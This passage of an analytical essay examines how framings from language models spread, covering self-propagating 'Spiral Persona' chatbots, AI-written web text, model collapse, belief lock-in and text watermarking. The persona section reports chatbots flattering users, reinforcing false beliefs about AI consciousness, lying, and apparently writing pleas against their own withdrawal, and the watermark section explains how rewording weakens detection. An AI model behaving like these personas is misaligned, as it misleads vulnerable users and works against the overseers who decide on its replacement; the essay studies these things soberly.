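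A framing has no win rate, so there is little basis for success bias, as the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggested. A source's success at other tasks could still matter. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) argues that people learn from rewards whom to copy, instead of following fixed rules. This could help explain how trust in a chatbot's spreadsheet formulas might carry over to its opinions.

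A framing also depends less on success bias than the network strategy did, because it is much easier to learn. The table applies the earlier formulas to both, starting with three users in eight. The 45% comes from the pilot study, and the 95% is an invented figure for a framing that fits in one sentence.

| Chance that a pupil learns it | Share after four generations if learners copy the best of five | Share if they copy at random |
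|---|---|---|
| 45% (network strategy) | 42% | 1.5% |
| 95% (simple framing) | 95% | 31% |

The right-hand column applies to a framing that nobody can score. The framing still declines, but slowly, and each user needs only 1.05 pupils on average to keep it going, compared with 2.2 for the network strategy. A slightly more appealing sentence or a slightly more respected speaker could be enough to stop the decline. Weak content and prestige biases could therefore sustain a framing, whereas the strategy would need a strong success bias.

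The 95% may be too high, because learning a framing is different from accepting it. Participants in the game had no reason to refuse 400 points, but a driver may repeat the queue framing perfectly and still think the charge is a tax. If half of the people who learn the framing reject it, each user needs more than two pupils for it to keep spreading, and weak biases are no longer enough.

People may also treat an audience's reaction as a score. The commuter's friend can see whether a remark gets a laugh, and anyone can see how many likes a post receives. Success bias would then favour whichever version pleases an audience, such as the joke about traffic, over the chatbot's four careful paragraphs. Unlike the score in the network game, which measured how well a strategy solved the puzzle, likes do not measure how well a framing explains road charges.

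Framings from language models, including the queue framing, often don't meet the first of the three conditions, because people can think of them on their own or read them elsewhere. Even if such a framing lasted for years after chatbots stopped using it, the chatbots might not have made any lasting difference.

Researchers could test the role of scores by rerunning the network experiment and showing learners how many people had copied each player instead of how many points the player had earned. The machines' strategy would start with no advantage, and learners might follow a popular but cautious player. A second experiment could replace the strategy with a machine's framing of a local dispute and show learners either popularity counts or no counts. If the framing lasted in both versions after the machines were removed, and rarely appeared in all-human populations, its content would be the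 most likely reason it lasted.

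## Chatbot personas spread by their users

In spring 2025, some ChatGPT users began to spread the personas their chatbots had taken on. Each persona had a name, a way of writing and a story about itself, usually that it had become conscious. Adele Lopez, who read hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, named them Spiral Personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) because spirals kept recurring in their messages. Users were posting prompts, manifestos and symbols, and other people used some of the prompts to bring out similar personas in their own chatbots.

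Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and only a few until the start of April, when the number rose suddenly. She suspects that an update to ChatGPT on 27 March caused the rise. Users often credited a new feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but it arrived on 10 April, after the rise had begun. The update that became notorious for flattering users came even later. The "vast majority" of cases started with the language model GPT-4o, which is less surprising given that, by a figure she cites, it was answering about 65% of ChatGPT queries.

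### From awakening to recovery

| Month in 2025 | What typically happened |
|---|---|
| April | A user reports that ChatGPT has "awakened", or that a being has emerged in their chats |
| May | The user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto, and the two start writing posts together |
| June | The pair begins a project, such as spreading prompts, founding a forum or campaigning for AI rights |
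| July | The chatbot writes almost all of the user's comments, and some users paste messages back and forth so that two personas can converse |
| August | Many users stop, some after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie |

Few cases followed this timetable exactly. Lopez says the timing and order varied, and that she arranged the stages partly to tell the story. Many users never began a project. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, she estimated that about 30% of users did.

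The users posted several kinds of text:

- Seeds are short prompts for bringing out a Spiral Persona in a new chat. Most describe or evoke the character, often in imitation computer code.
- Spores store the details of one particular persona, so that its user can restore it later or move it to another language model.
- Manifestos discuss consciousness, recursion and the Spiral at length. Some list rights for AI, such as a right to memory.
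- Strings of emoji and alchemical symbols serve as signatures, and sometimes as whole messages.

### Exact prompts and rebuilt personas

Seeds change very little as they spread, because users paste them instead of retelling them from memory. But the language model has to reconstruct the persona from the seed in every new chat. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced the right sort of persona. One reader who replied to her had condensed a persona into a short text, and reported that it brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Language models that reason before they answer tended to drop the persona.

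People can copy symbols exactly too, but their meaning is much less stable. Lopez asked five language models to translate one message made of symbols. Three translations shared similar themes of freedom and connection, one model's output gave the message no meaning, and Kimi K2 turned it into tips for protecting human imagination. In another exchange, the messages switched to base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The users presumably could not read the messages they were pasting, so the content could hardly have influenced their decision to pass them on. Some of the coded text was also corrupted, and its spelling was worse.

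Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested how much exact copying matters, although their chains consisted entirely of AI agents. Each agent exchanged messages with the next and then lost its memory of the conversation, keeping only the files it had written. When agents passed on an ideology in their own words, its content often changed within ten handovers. One message began as a claim that the agents owed their existence to American technology and ended as a note about the operating system they ran on. The altered messages spread just as well as the originals had. An instruction to copy the text word for word was one effective remedy for these changes.

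If the language model rebuilds most of the persona itself, a seed may carry very little information. In the discussion under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, one reader compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they already could. The agent experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues supports the comparison. They had a language model write new self-spreading messages and compared them with messages that had done well over rounds of selection. Talk of resonance, waves and echoes appeared in 29% of the new messages and 22% of the selected ones, so it came from the language model and not from selection. The model may have picked up the theme from Spiral posts on the web. But another of Lopez's readers, John David Pressman, had already documented similar themes in AI writing by 2024, including recursion and "the void".

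### Chosen people in a new era

Lopez thinks many users were hopeful because a new era seemed to be starting and they felt special for seeing it early. Their chatbots gave them titles such as "Flamebearer" and often became their friends or romantic partners. This may be why seed prompts were worth spreading as well as manifestos. Anyone who pastes a seed into ChatGPT can get a persona of their own, which may make them feel special in a way that reading a stranger's manifesto wouldn't.

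The idea of a conscious chatbot is also memorable. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, compare it to a ghost or a god, which breaks a few expectations about persons and meets the rest. Content of roughly this kind had the largest effect on recall in the experiment with creation myths. But memory matters less when people can paste the text, so the idea's oddness may have helped it spread mainly by attracting attention.

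Spiral Personas appealed to a narrow group of people, and one reader found the texts "intensely, repulsively boring". The strongest predictors Lopez noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but she had no comparison group of similar ChatGPT users who had never encountered a Spiral Persona.

These users credited their personas by name, unlike the commuter, who never mentioned the chatbot. But they were less clear about where the personas' ideas came from. Some were upset to find insights from their own chats in other people's posts, and thought someone had leaked or stolen them.

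### How far it spread between people

Those complaints suggest that many users got the same ideas separately from the same language model, though they could also have read the ideas online and forgotten. The sudden rise in April also suggests this, since spread from person to person usually starts slowly. Lopez wrote in 2025 that in the few transcripts she had found, users had often started with a seed, but in 2026 CivAI published her view that the personas usually appeared spontaneously.

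Suppose 30% of users start a project, every project spreads seeds, seeds work half the time, and each working seed gains a new user. For seeds alone to sustain the spread, each project must then get about seven people to try one, since $1/(0.3 \times 0.5) \approx 6.7$. With fewer, the number of new users shrinks from one generation to the next. Real projects would have needed more than seven, because not every project spread seeds and a working seed didn't always win someone over. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. People can copy a prompt without leaving a comment, but GPT-4o probably supplied most of the new cases directly.

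The number of cases is also unclear. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 at one point in 2025, across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X, and calls it uncertain. Loupia's *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (2026) reports the estimate as a count of recorded cases, again dropping the uncertainty. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users according to NPR (2026), so 10,000 cases would be about one in 80,000 users. But if only one in a hundred affected users posted about it, the total would be a million.

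NPR also reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Psychosis is a different problem from the Spiral cases, only a minority of which Lopez found to involve it. Her sample may also make the personas look more alike than they were, because she treated certain alchemical symbols as a good sign of a persona and could more easily have missed those with other imagery.

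### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The change could have shown how much the personas depended on one language model, but users campaigned for GPT-4o's return and OpenAI restored it within days. An OpenAI employee said that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the pleas he received.

According to CivAI, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have stopped posting about the Spiral since August. This drop doesn't show whether the personas were appealing enough for users to keep posting about them without a model that could produce them, because users never really lost access to such models. GPT-4o came back, and users also moved their personas to Claude, Gemini and other language models. People also often drop new hobbies, and Lopez gives no figure for how many comparable accounts would have stopped posting anyway.

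Researchers have studied a neighbouring community more systematically. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit group for people with AI partners, and examines how the topics and mood changed when GPT-5 came out. For the Spiral communities, Pollak and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that attempts to quantify even the possible spike of spring 2025 were "not yet available".

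### Parasites, memes or role-play

Lopez calls a persona a parasite when it harms its user and the user's actions help it persist or multiply. The persona need not intend either effect. She judges most cases harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs. She thinks the pattern most likely arose without a plan, but takes seriously the possibility that some personas pursued goals of their own. One decoded exchange contained a schedule for posting on X, Reddit and Medium, though a language model can write such a plan as fiction. She describes the personas' schemes for replacing civilisation as "very silly".

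Several of Lopez's readers saw the personas as ordinary memes, ideas that spread because people pass them on, with chatbots as a new carrier. One pointed to predecessors such as Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Another objected that her account was like describing Christians as hosts of an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is suffering has a good reason to post on its behalf. Lopez replied that a host can mean well and still have a parasite. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing what people believe about them.

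Role-play could explain how the personas arise. A language model tends to continue a conversation in whatever character fits, and the few personas that opposed Spiralism seemed to mirror their users' views. One user believed in a persona for six months, until a newer Claude model challenged its claims. ChatGPT then said it had only been trying to please. As Lopez points out in CivAI's article, that answer may also have been an attempt to please, so it is poor evidence of what had happened earlier.

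Chat logs are better evidence of whether the user or the chatbot led the conversation. At least in the logs described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the influence ran both ways. One user fed the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. Another brought articles arguing against AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them.

The role-play may not have felt like a game to users. Pollak and colleagues compare the process to making a tulpa, an imagined companion whose maker practises for months until it seems to act by itself. Chatbot users don't have to imagine both sides of the conversation, as a tulpa's maker does, because the chatbot supplies one side from the first day.

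The three readings can all be partly right. A user could steer a chatbot into a role-play, spread the prompt as a meme and be harmed in the process. An experiment could at least separate the contributions of the prompt, the language model and the user. Researchers would give the same seed prompts to several language models and continue each chat with scripted users, some credulous and some sceptical. They could then check whether the resulting personas resembled the seed's original persona, resembled the language model's other personas or reflected the user's beliefs.

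### Predictions from parasitology

Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. Douglas treats the persona as a symptom and the underlying pattern of information as the parasite, so a sincerely friendly persona could still belong to a harmful pattern. In biology, parasites that need long contact with a host tend to do it less damage than parasites that can survive outside it. By analogy, personas in long private relationships should become fairly mild, while those that get their users to post everywhere can afford to do more harm. Four predictions follow:

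- Within about a year, distinct strains should appear that specialise in different ways of spreading.
- Features that help a persona spread, such as campaigning for AI rights, should persist, while decoration such as spirals should change more easily.
- If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months.
- Cases should become either very mild or severe, with fewer in between. Douglas is especially unsure of this one.

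Douglas wrote that if everything still looked the same in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. Accounts from August and September 2026 describe the same spirals, talk of consciousness and calls for AI rights, but they rely heavily on the cases Lopez collected in 2025 and would probably miss a new strain. Douglas would also count it against the theory if single personas spread in several ways. In 2025 they often did, combining seeds, forums and manifestos in one project. The theory also predicts that evasion will arise largely through selection, but users who founded their own forums when moderators removed their posts were probably evading moderation on purpose.

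The agent experiment offers mixed evidence on the second prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues found themes of consciousness and persistence in 96% of new messages and 99% of selected ones, while talk of a coming "great convergence" fell from 50% to 14%. Douglas expects roughly this split. But the language of resonance and science fiction declined only slightly, and harmful messages spread less well on average without these themes, so some of the language that seems decorative may help messages spread. They also found several attempts at self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none was very successful.

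Distinct strains of persona may never form, because anyone can paste two seeds into one prompt, whereas a biological parasite's genes mostly stay together. Douglas lists this kind of mixing among the reasons the predictions could fail.

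## AI-written text on the web and in training data

The Spiral users' manifestos are on public websites, where developers collect text to train new language models. They are a small part of the AI-written text there. In August 2026 the Pew Research Center published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of the 49 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, made between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored all 490,000 pages with Open Pangram, a classifier whose scores range from 0 (written by a human) to 1 (written by AI).

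In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, which the researchers counted as a sign that AI had written or substantially edited the page. Many of the pages that scored lower are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its release, 35% scored at least 0.2. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and the sites that date their pages may use AI more or less than other sites.

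In the 2026 snapshots, the classifier flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies.

The researchers also counted constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y". On pages published after ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.72 in late 2025, then slipped to 2.36. More than half of the rise came within the first six months. The early figure comes only from pages at most seven months old, so the near-tripling starts from a small sample. The construction is closer to a framing than "delve" is, because it offers readers one view in place of another ("The charge isn't just a tax, it's a price for queueing"). The count does not record which views these sentences recommend.

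### What a classifier's errors do to the count

Open Pangram misses some AI-written pages and flags some human ones. Let $a$ be the true share of AI-written pages, $S$ the share of those that the classifier flags, and $F$ the share of human pages it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then

$$q = aS + (1-a)F \quad\text{so}\quad a = \frac{q-F}{S-F}$$

The classifier flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT existed, so this example uses $F = 0.01$. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports an $S$ of 0.72 on a set of English test texts. With these values, if the classifier flags 10% of pages, the true share is $0.09/0.71$, or about 12.7%. Out of 10,000 pages, AI wrote about 1,270. The classifier finds about 910 of them, misses about 360 and wrongly flags about 90 human pages. This illustrates the method but does not correct Pew's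 figure, because Visokay and colleagues used a different cut-off score.

False flags matter more where AI text is rare. The classifier flagged 1.0% of .edu pages in 2026, but it had already flagged 0.6% of them in early 2021, so more than half of the recent flags could be mistakes. False flags matter most when judging a single text, because a formula that corrects an average can't show whether a particular text was flagged by mistake. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial classifier had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI.

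Pew found that Open Pangram and the same company's commercial classifier agreed on 96% of pages. This offers limited reassurance, because most pages are human-written and two classifiers that flagged pages at random would have agreed on about 90%. Visokay and colleagues also found that a later commercial version tends to miss the same texts as the open one.

Their estimate, based on 5.1 million pages in all languages, corrects for such errors. They estimate that 22.9–24.4% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%, three times Pew's figure. They criticise Pew for reporting an uncorrected share, but the worked example suggests that correcting it would close little of the gap. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and their inclusion rules removed about 42% of what Common Crawl captures. If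 Pew's samples included the kinds of pages these rules removed, and AI had written none of them, the English share would fall from 32.8% to 19%, and a classifier with the errors above would flag 14% or 15% of pages. Different cut-offs may explain the rest of the gap.

Their estimate is probably less certain than its narrow range implies. They estimate that the classifier catches only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, based on text from language models of around 2023. If it catches more of today's AI text, their figure of 17% for non-English pages is too high.

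AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service, and on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group, which includes the Internet Archive. Many of the least-linked pages probably have few readers, although links don't directly measure visits. These pages may influence model training more than what people copy directly, because crawlers collect pages regardless of how many people read them.

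### How a framing could supply itself

Suppose chatbots favour the queue framing of the road charge. Users repeat it in posts, and websites publish AI-written guides that contain it. Developers train new language models on those pages, and the new chatbots give the framing to people who never used the old ones. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of feedback in its programme for future research. Researchers have measured several of the steps separately but have seen the whole loop only in simulations.

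In the mathematical model at the start, a neutral framing died out once the language model stopped supplying it. A loop prevents this only if each new language model uses the framing more often than its training text does. Let $g$ be the factor by which it does so. As before, $h$ is the language model's share of copying and $m$ the share of copies between people that fail. While the framing is rare, its share is multiplied each round by $hg + (1-h)(1-m)$, so it lasts only if

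$$g > \frac{1-(1-h)(1-m)}{h}$$

With $h = 0.01$ and $m = 0.05$, the framing survives only if the language model uses it about six times as often as people do. If the model uses it just as often as people do ($g = 1$), the framing dies out almost as fast as it would without a loop.

AI-written training text lowers this threshold. Suppose earlier language models wrote a quarter of the text on the subject and used the framing six times as often as people. The framing would then be about 2.2 times as common in the combined text as in people's own writing, and a new model would have to use it only 2.7 times as often as the combined text does to keep the loop going. Language models can exaggerate the use of words this much. GPT-4 Turbo raised the odds of "delve" about a hundredfold when it edited abstracts, but nobody has measured the effect for framings.

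### From web page to answer

The best evidence that published text can change a language model's framing comes from research on government-scripted news, not AI-written text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the total but as many as 24% of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

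The researchers then trained the language model Llama-2-13b further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. These documents came last and all together in its training, so the same number scattered through the original training data would probably have had less effect.

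Commercial chatbots show a matching pattern. When nine people compared answers to the same questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Training data could explain this difference, but a question's language could also affect the answer in other ways.

These results suggest that a framing's share of the text on its own subject matters more than its share of the web. Few pages discuss any one city's road charge, so a few dozen AI-written guides could make up much of the text about it in a language model's training data. A language can also have little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the Uyghur text in the web data it examined.

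### What training on AI output narrows

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in AI models that train on the output of earlier ones. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that rare events vanish from such models and their behaviour narrows. Suppose one in 1,000 documents written by a language model frames road charges as an issue of children's lung health, and a new model trains on 1,000 of these documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains this framing. If none does, the new model and its successors have no examples to learn it from. Real training sets are far larger, which slows this kind of loss, but language models also tend to overuse common phrases and ideas.

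Adding human text to training data can restore what is lost by training on AI output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on AI output, and that a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. Theorists disagree on how much is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from a simplified mathematical case that even 1% real data changes the outcome, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% AI-written data can stop a model from improving.

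Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A language model that has stopped getting worse with each generation may still be worse than one trained only on text written by people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the stricter standard of comparing each model with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

More human data may not solve the problem of AI-supplied framings in training data. A commuter's letter to the council complaining about the ring road counts as human text even if its framing came from a writing assistant. Adding a million such letters to the training data would restore people's wording and anecdotes, but not the framings they might have thought of unaided.

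The measured loss of variety in web text is modest. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English text from sites newly archived between August 2022 and May 2025. By May 2025, about 35% of these sites were AI-written or AI-assisted. The AI sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, but both groups scored very low, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical. The AI sites were also about twice as positive in tone. Subject matter may explain some of both differences, since sites that sell things tend to be positive and similar to one another whoever writes them.

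Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy or stylistic variety as AI text became more common. But they compared only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a small change.

### Beliefs that return as evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what happens when a language model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. In their mathematical model, the users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes measurements, tells the language model what they believe and receives a summary of everyone's beliefs. The summary includes the users' own earlier reports, but they treat it as independent evidence, so they count those reports twice. The next summary includes the resulting beliefs.

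Let there be $N-1$ users. The language model gives each user's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the language model's a weight of $\lambda_2$. When confidence travels from the language model to the users and back, it returns multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this value is above 1, the echo outgrows the new measurements and everyone becomes certain of a wrong number; otherwise, they find the right one. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause permanent error, or lock-in.

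This result depends on the language model counting 100 repetitions of a belief as 100 separate pieces of evidence. If it averaged its users' beliefs instead, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$ and the product would reduce to $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require users to trust the language model more than they trust themselves. The users in this model also never talk to one another, and they are estimating a number that has a true value, whereas the question of whether a road charge is fair has no such answer.

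Qiu and colleagues also ran a text-based simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme. Because the same model played every part, the group may have drifted towards the model's usual opinion, as retellings drift towards an attractor.

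Their evidence from real people comes from about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Over roughly a year, the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed for GPT-4 but widened for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a new version. A further check on the heaviest users found a negative effect on all six measures of variety, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Users may have brought different tasks to the new versions. The data also do not show that the new versions had learned from earlier users' narrowed messages, which a feedback loop would require.

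### Variation within groups

Less variety could also slow a group's progress. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, simulate people who copy the most skilled member of their group. Most learners fall short of that person by about $\alpha$, but results vary by an amount $\beta$, and a lucky few do better than the person they copied. If all $N$ members copy the same person, these assumptions imply that the group's best score changes each generation by an average of

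$$-\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

In one of the paper's comparisons, using AI for advice cuts $\alpha$ by 20% and $\beta$ by 5%, while letting it do most of the work halves both. The table shows the effect of these cuts on a group of 1,000, with invented starting values of $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
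|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| For advice | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| To do most of the work | −1.7 | +1.7 |

In the simulations, people who handed most of the work to AI did better than their neighbours, so others imitated them. Once everyone did this, the group improved at half its old speed. The habit took over when anyone could learn it from anyone. Using AI for advice could become the norm instead if people learned their AI habits mostly within their own group, because groups that kept more variety eventually did better. In one set of runs, this required more than about 90% of such learning to stay inside the group.

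Zhong and colleagues assumed the sizes of the cuts, and they acknowledge that the theory they built on lacks strong empirical support. There is measured evidence that AI reduces variety in a single task. For example, the stories by GPT-4 Turbo were much more alike than those by people. The slowdown over generations has appeared only in simulations, and it concerns skills that have a score, which framings don't have.

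### What works against the loop

Developers can filter AI-written pages out of their training data, and *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) proposes a method. Unless the text carries a watermark, a filter has to rely on a classifier or on records of where the text came from. Suppose AI wrote 25% of the pages, and the classifier catches 72% of those and wrongly removes 4.5% of human-written pages, the error rate that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages. The AI share would fall to about 9%. The same classifier wrongly flagged 28.5% of human-written pages that mix English with another language, so removing the flagged pages could itself reduce variety in the training data.

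Competition between language models may preserve more framings. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that language models' judgements of political figures varied with the models' region and language of origin. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model becomes more fragile when its AI-written training data comes from a few sources instead of many. But someone who uses only one chatbot may never see the framings that others produce.

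Developers can also change a language model's habits on purpose. Zhong and colleagues suggest a possible cycle in which developers notice that outputs have become too similar and restore some variety, and then the outputs converge again. The recent dip in "it's not just X, it's Y" could come from such changes, from writers who delete the phrase, or from chance. Developers' changes can also reduce variety. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes rules that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

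Readers' dislike of AI writing gives publishers a reason to avoid it. In the survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 83% of American adults tended to agree that individual writing styles were giving way to a uniform voice, and 72% that online writing increasingly felt sanitised and artificially cheerful. People who rarely used AI held these views more often than regular users. These complaints are mostly about style, so a writer can address them by deleting a few phrases without changing the framing.

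## Tracing a framing back to a language model

Suppose a council officer reads fifty letters about the road charge, and a dozen of them describe traffic as a queue. Whether the officer can find out if a chatbot had a part in them depends on what there is to trace. A chart attached to a letter can carry a signed record of the software that made it. The letter's wording may contain a statistical pattern that a developer put there. Neither kind of mark stays with the idea that traffic is like a queue, because people can express it in any words they like.

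### Signed records on files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed records. When a program creates or edits an image, it records what it did, computes a short digital fingerprint of the image and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later alters the image without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. This makes a record hard to forge, but anyone can delete it.

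According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude attaches records to supported file types to mark them as AI-generated, and a free tool reads these records. People can accidentally lose a record by converting the file, saving it again or taking a screenshot. If a commuter asks Claude for a chart of queueing times and a friend posts a screenshot of it, the screenshot is a new file with no record.

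An intact record shows that a file passed through Claude, but it doesn't prove that Claude supplied the content, because people also use Claude to convert or tidy files they made themselves. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), developers need not keep a full history of a file, and their marks should not involve information about the person who created it.

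### Statistical watermarks in text

A paragraph copied from a chat window has no file to hold a record of its origin, so a watermark has to be in the words themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it often has several equally good choices, such as "overcast" and "grey" for a cold day. Normally a random number determines the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that in watermarked text, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The result looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it more often than chance would produce. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google has used SynthID on Gemini's text since 2024.

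The arithmetic is easier in a simpler scheme that United Nations University described before Anthropic published its method. There the key picks out some of the possible next words, and the language model slightly favours them. Suppose that half of all words count as marked by chance. A text of $n$ words by someone without the key will then contain about $n/2$ marked words, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. If a checker finds $k$ marked words, the distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

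$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

With 140 marked words out of 200, $z$ is 40/7.07, or 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score that high. If ordinary rewording leaves 110 marked words, $z$ falls to 1.4. About 9% of unmarked texts would score at least that high, so the result does not show that the passage was marked.

A little rewording is enough to reduce the count from 140 marked words to 110, because each mark depends on the preceding words as well as on the word itself. If it depends on the previous four words and someone replaces one word in four at random, the chance that a word and its four predecessors all survive is $0.75^5$, or 24%. The surplus of 40 marked words then shrinks to about ten. Real rewriting tends to leave whole phrases alone, so more of the pattern would usually survive than in this calculation.

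GeekWire reports that paraphrasing weakens a watermark but rarely erases it if the text is long enough. The table gives $z$ for a passage with 70% of its words marked, and for the same passage after rewording has cut that share to 55%.

| Length in words | As the language model wrote it | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 1,600 | 16.0 | 4.0 |

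Someone who checks a million human-written texts needs a strict cut-off. A cut-off of $z = 4$ would wrongly flag about 30 of them as marked. A reworded 1,600-word report would just reach that cut-off, but a reworded letter would not.

The friend's post about traffic has nine words. Even if a chatbot had written it and all nine were marked, one in 512 human-written posts of that length would match as well by chance, or nearly 2,000 in a million. A spoken summary carries no mark, because the speaker chooses the words. If the commuter talks for 200 words at lunch and somebody types them up, about 100 will count as marked, the same share as in any other human text.

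Watermarks are also sparse where the language model has little choice of words. Only "Mathematica" can plausibly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermarking key can't affect the choice. Similarly, a letter that Claude has only proofread may contain too few of Claude's word choices for a watermark to be detected.

For anyone tracing a framing, the opposite error of attributing it to a language model that only reworded the text matters more. If the commuter thinks of the queue framing unaided and asks Claude to rewrite the letter, the letter will still carry a strong watermark. A translation by Claude carries one too, whoever wrote the original. When a text passes through several companies' language models, each one rewords it using its own key, so a checker would mostly detect the last model's watermark. A watermark in the library article that Gemini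 retold a hundred times could show that Gemini wrote the final version, but not who first presented the renovation as a likely overspend.

The council officer may not be able to run the check, because Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and the media. It also recognises only Claude's watermark, so for now the officer would have to try one company after another. Most older AI text has no watermark, so watermark detection will never identify the ChatGPT text that people picked up framings from in 2023.

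### Following a claim through different wordings

To trace an idea, researchers have to recognise it in different words. People who study news and misinformation have long had the same problem with claims. In 2009 Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg followed quotations through about 90 million news articles and blog posts by linking versions that differed in a few words. Attention to a typical phrase peaked on blogs about two and a half hours after it peaked in the news.

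That method works only when texts share words. Newer methods use a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers then group sentences with similar embeddings and sort each group by date. Fact-checkers use the same technique to see whether a new post repeats a claim they have already checked.

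It is difficult to decide how similar two sentences must be to count as the same framing. "Drivers already pay in time" and "Traffic is a charge nobody collects" express the same framing but have no words in common. "Drivers already pay fuel tax" shares three words with the first sentence but is an argument against the road charge. A loose cut-off would group opponents of the charge with its supporters, while a strict one would treat versions of the same framing as unrelated remarks. Researchers therefore need people to read a sample of sentence pairs and count how often each mistake occurs.

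The earliest known use of a framing is rarely its first use, which makes its origin hard to date. If one use in 1,000 leaves a public, dated trace, about 1,000 uses will typically have happened by the time the first trace appears. If the total number of uses doubles every month, that takes about ten months. The real delay could be longer, because people talk about a topic such as road charges long before anyone writes about it.

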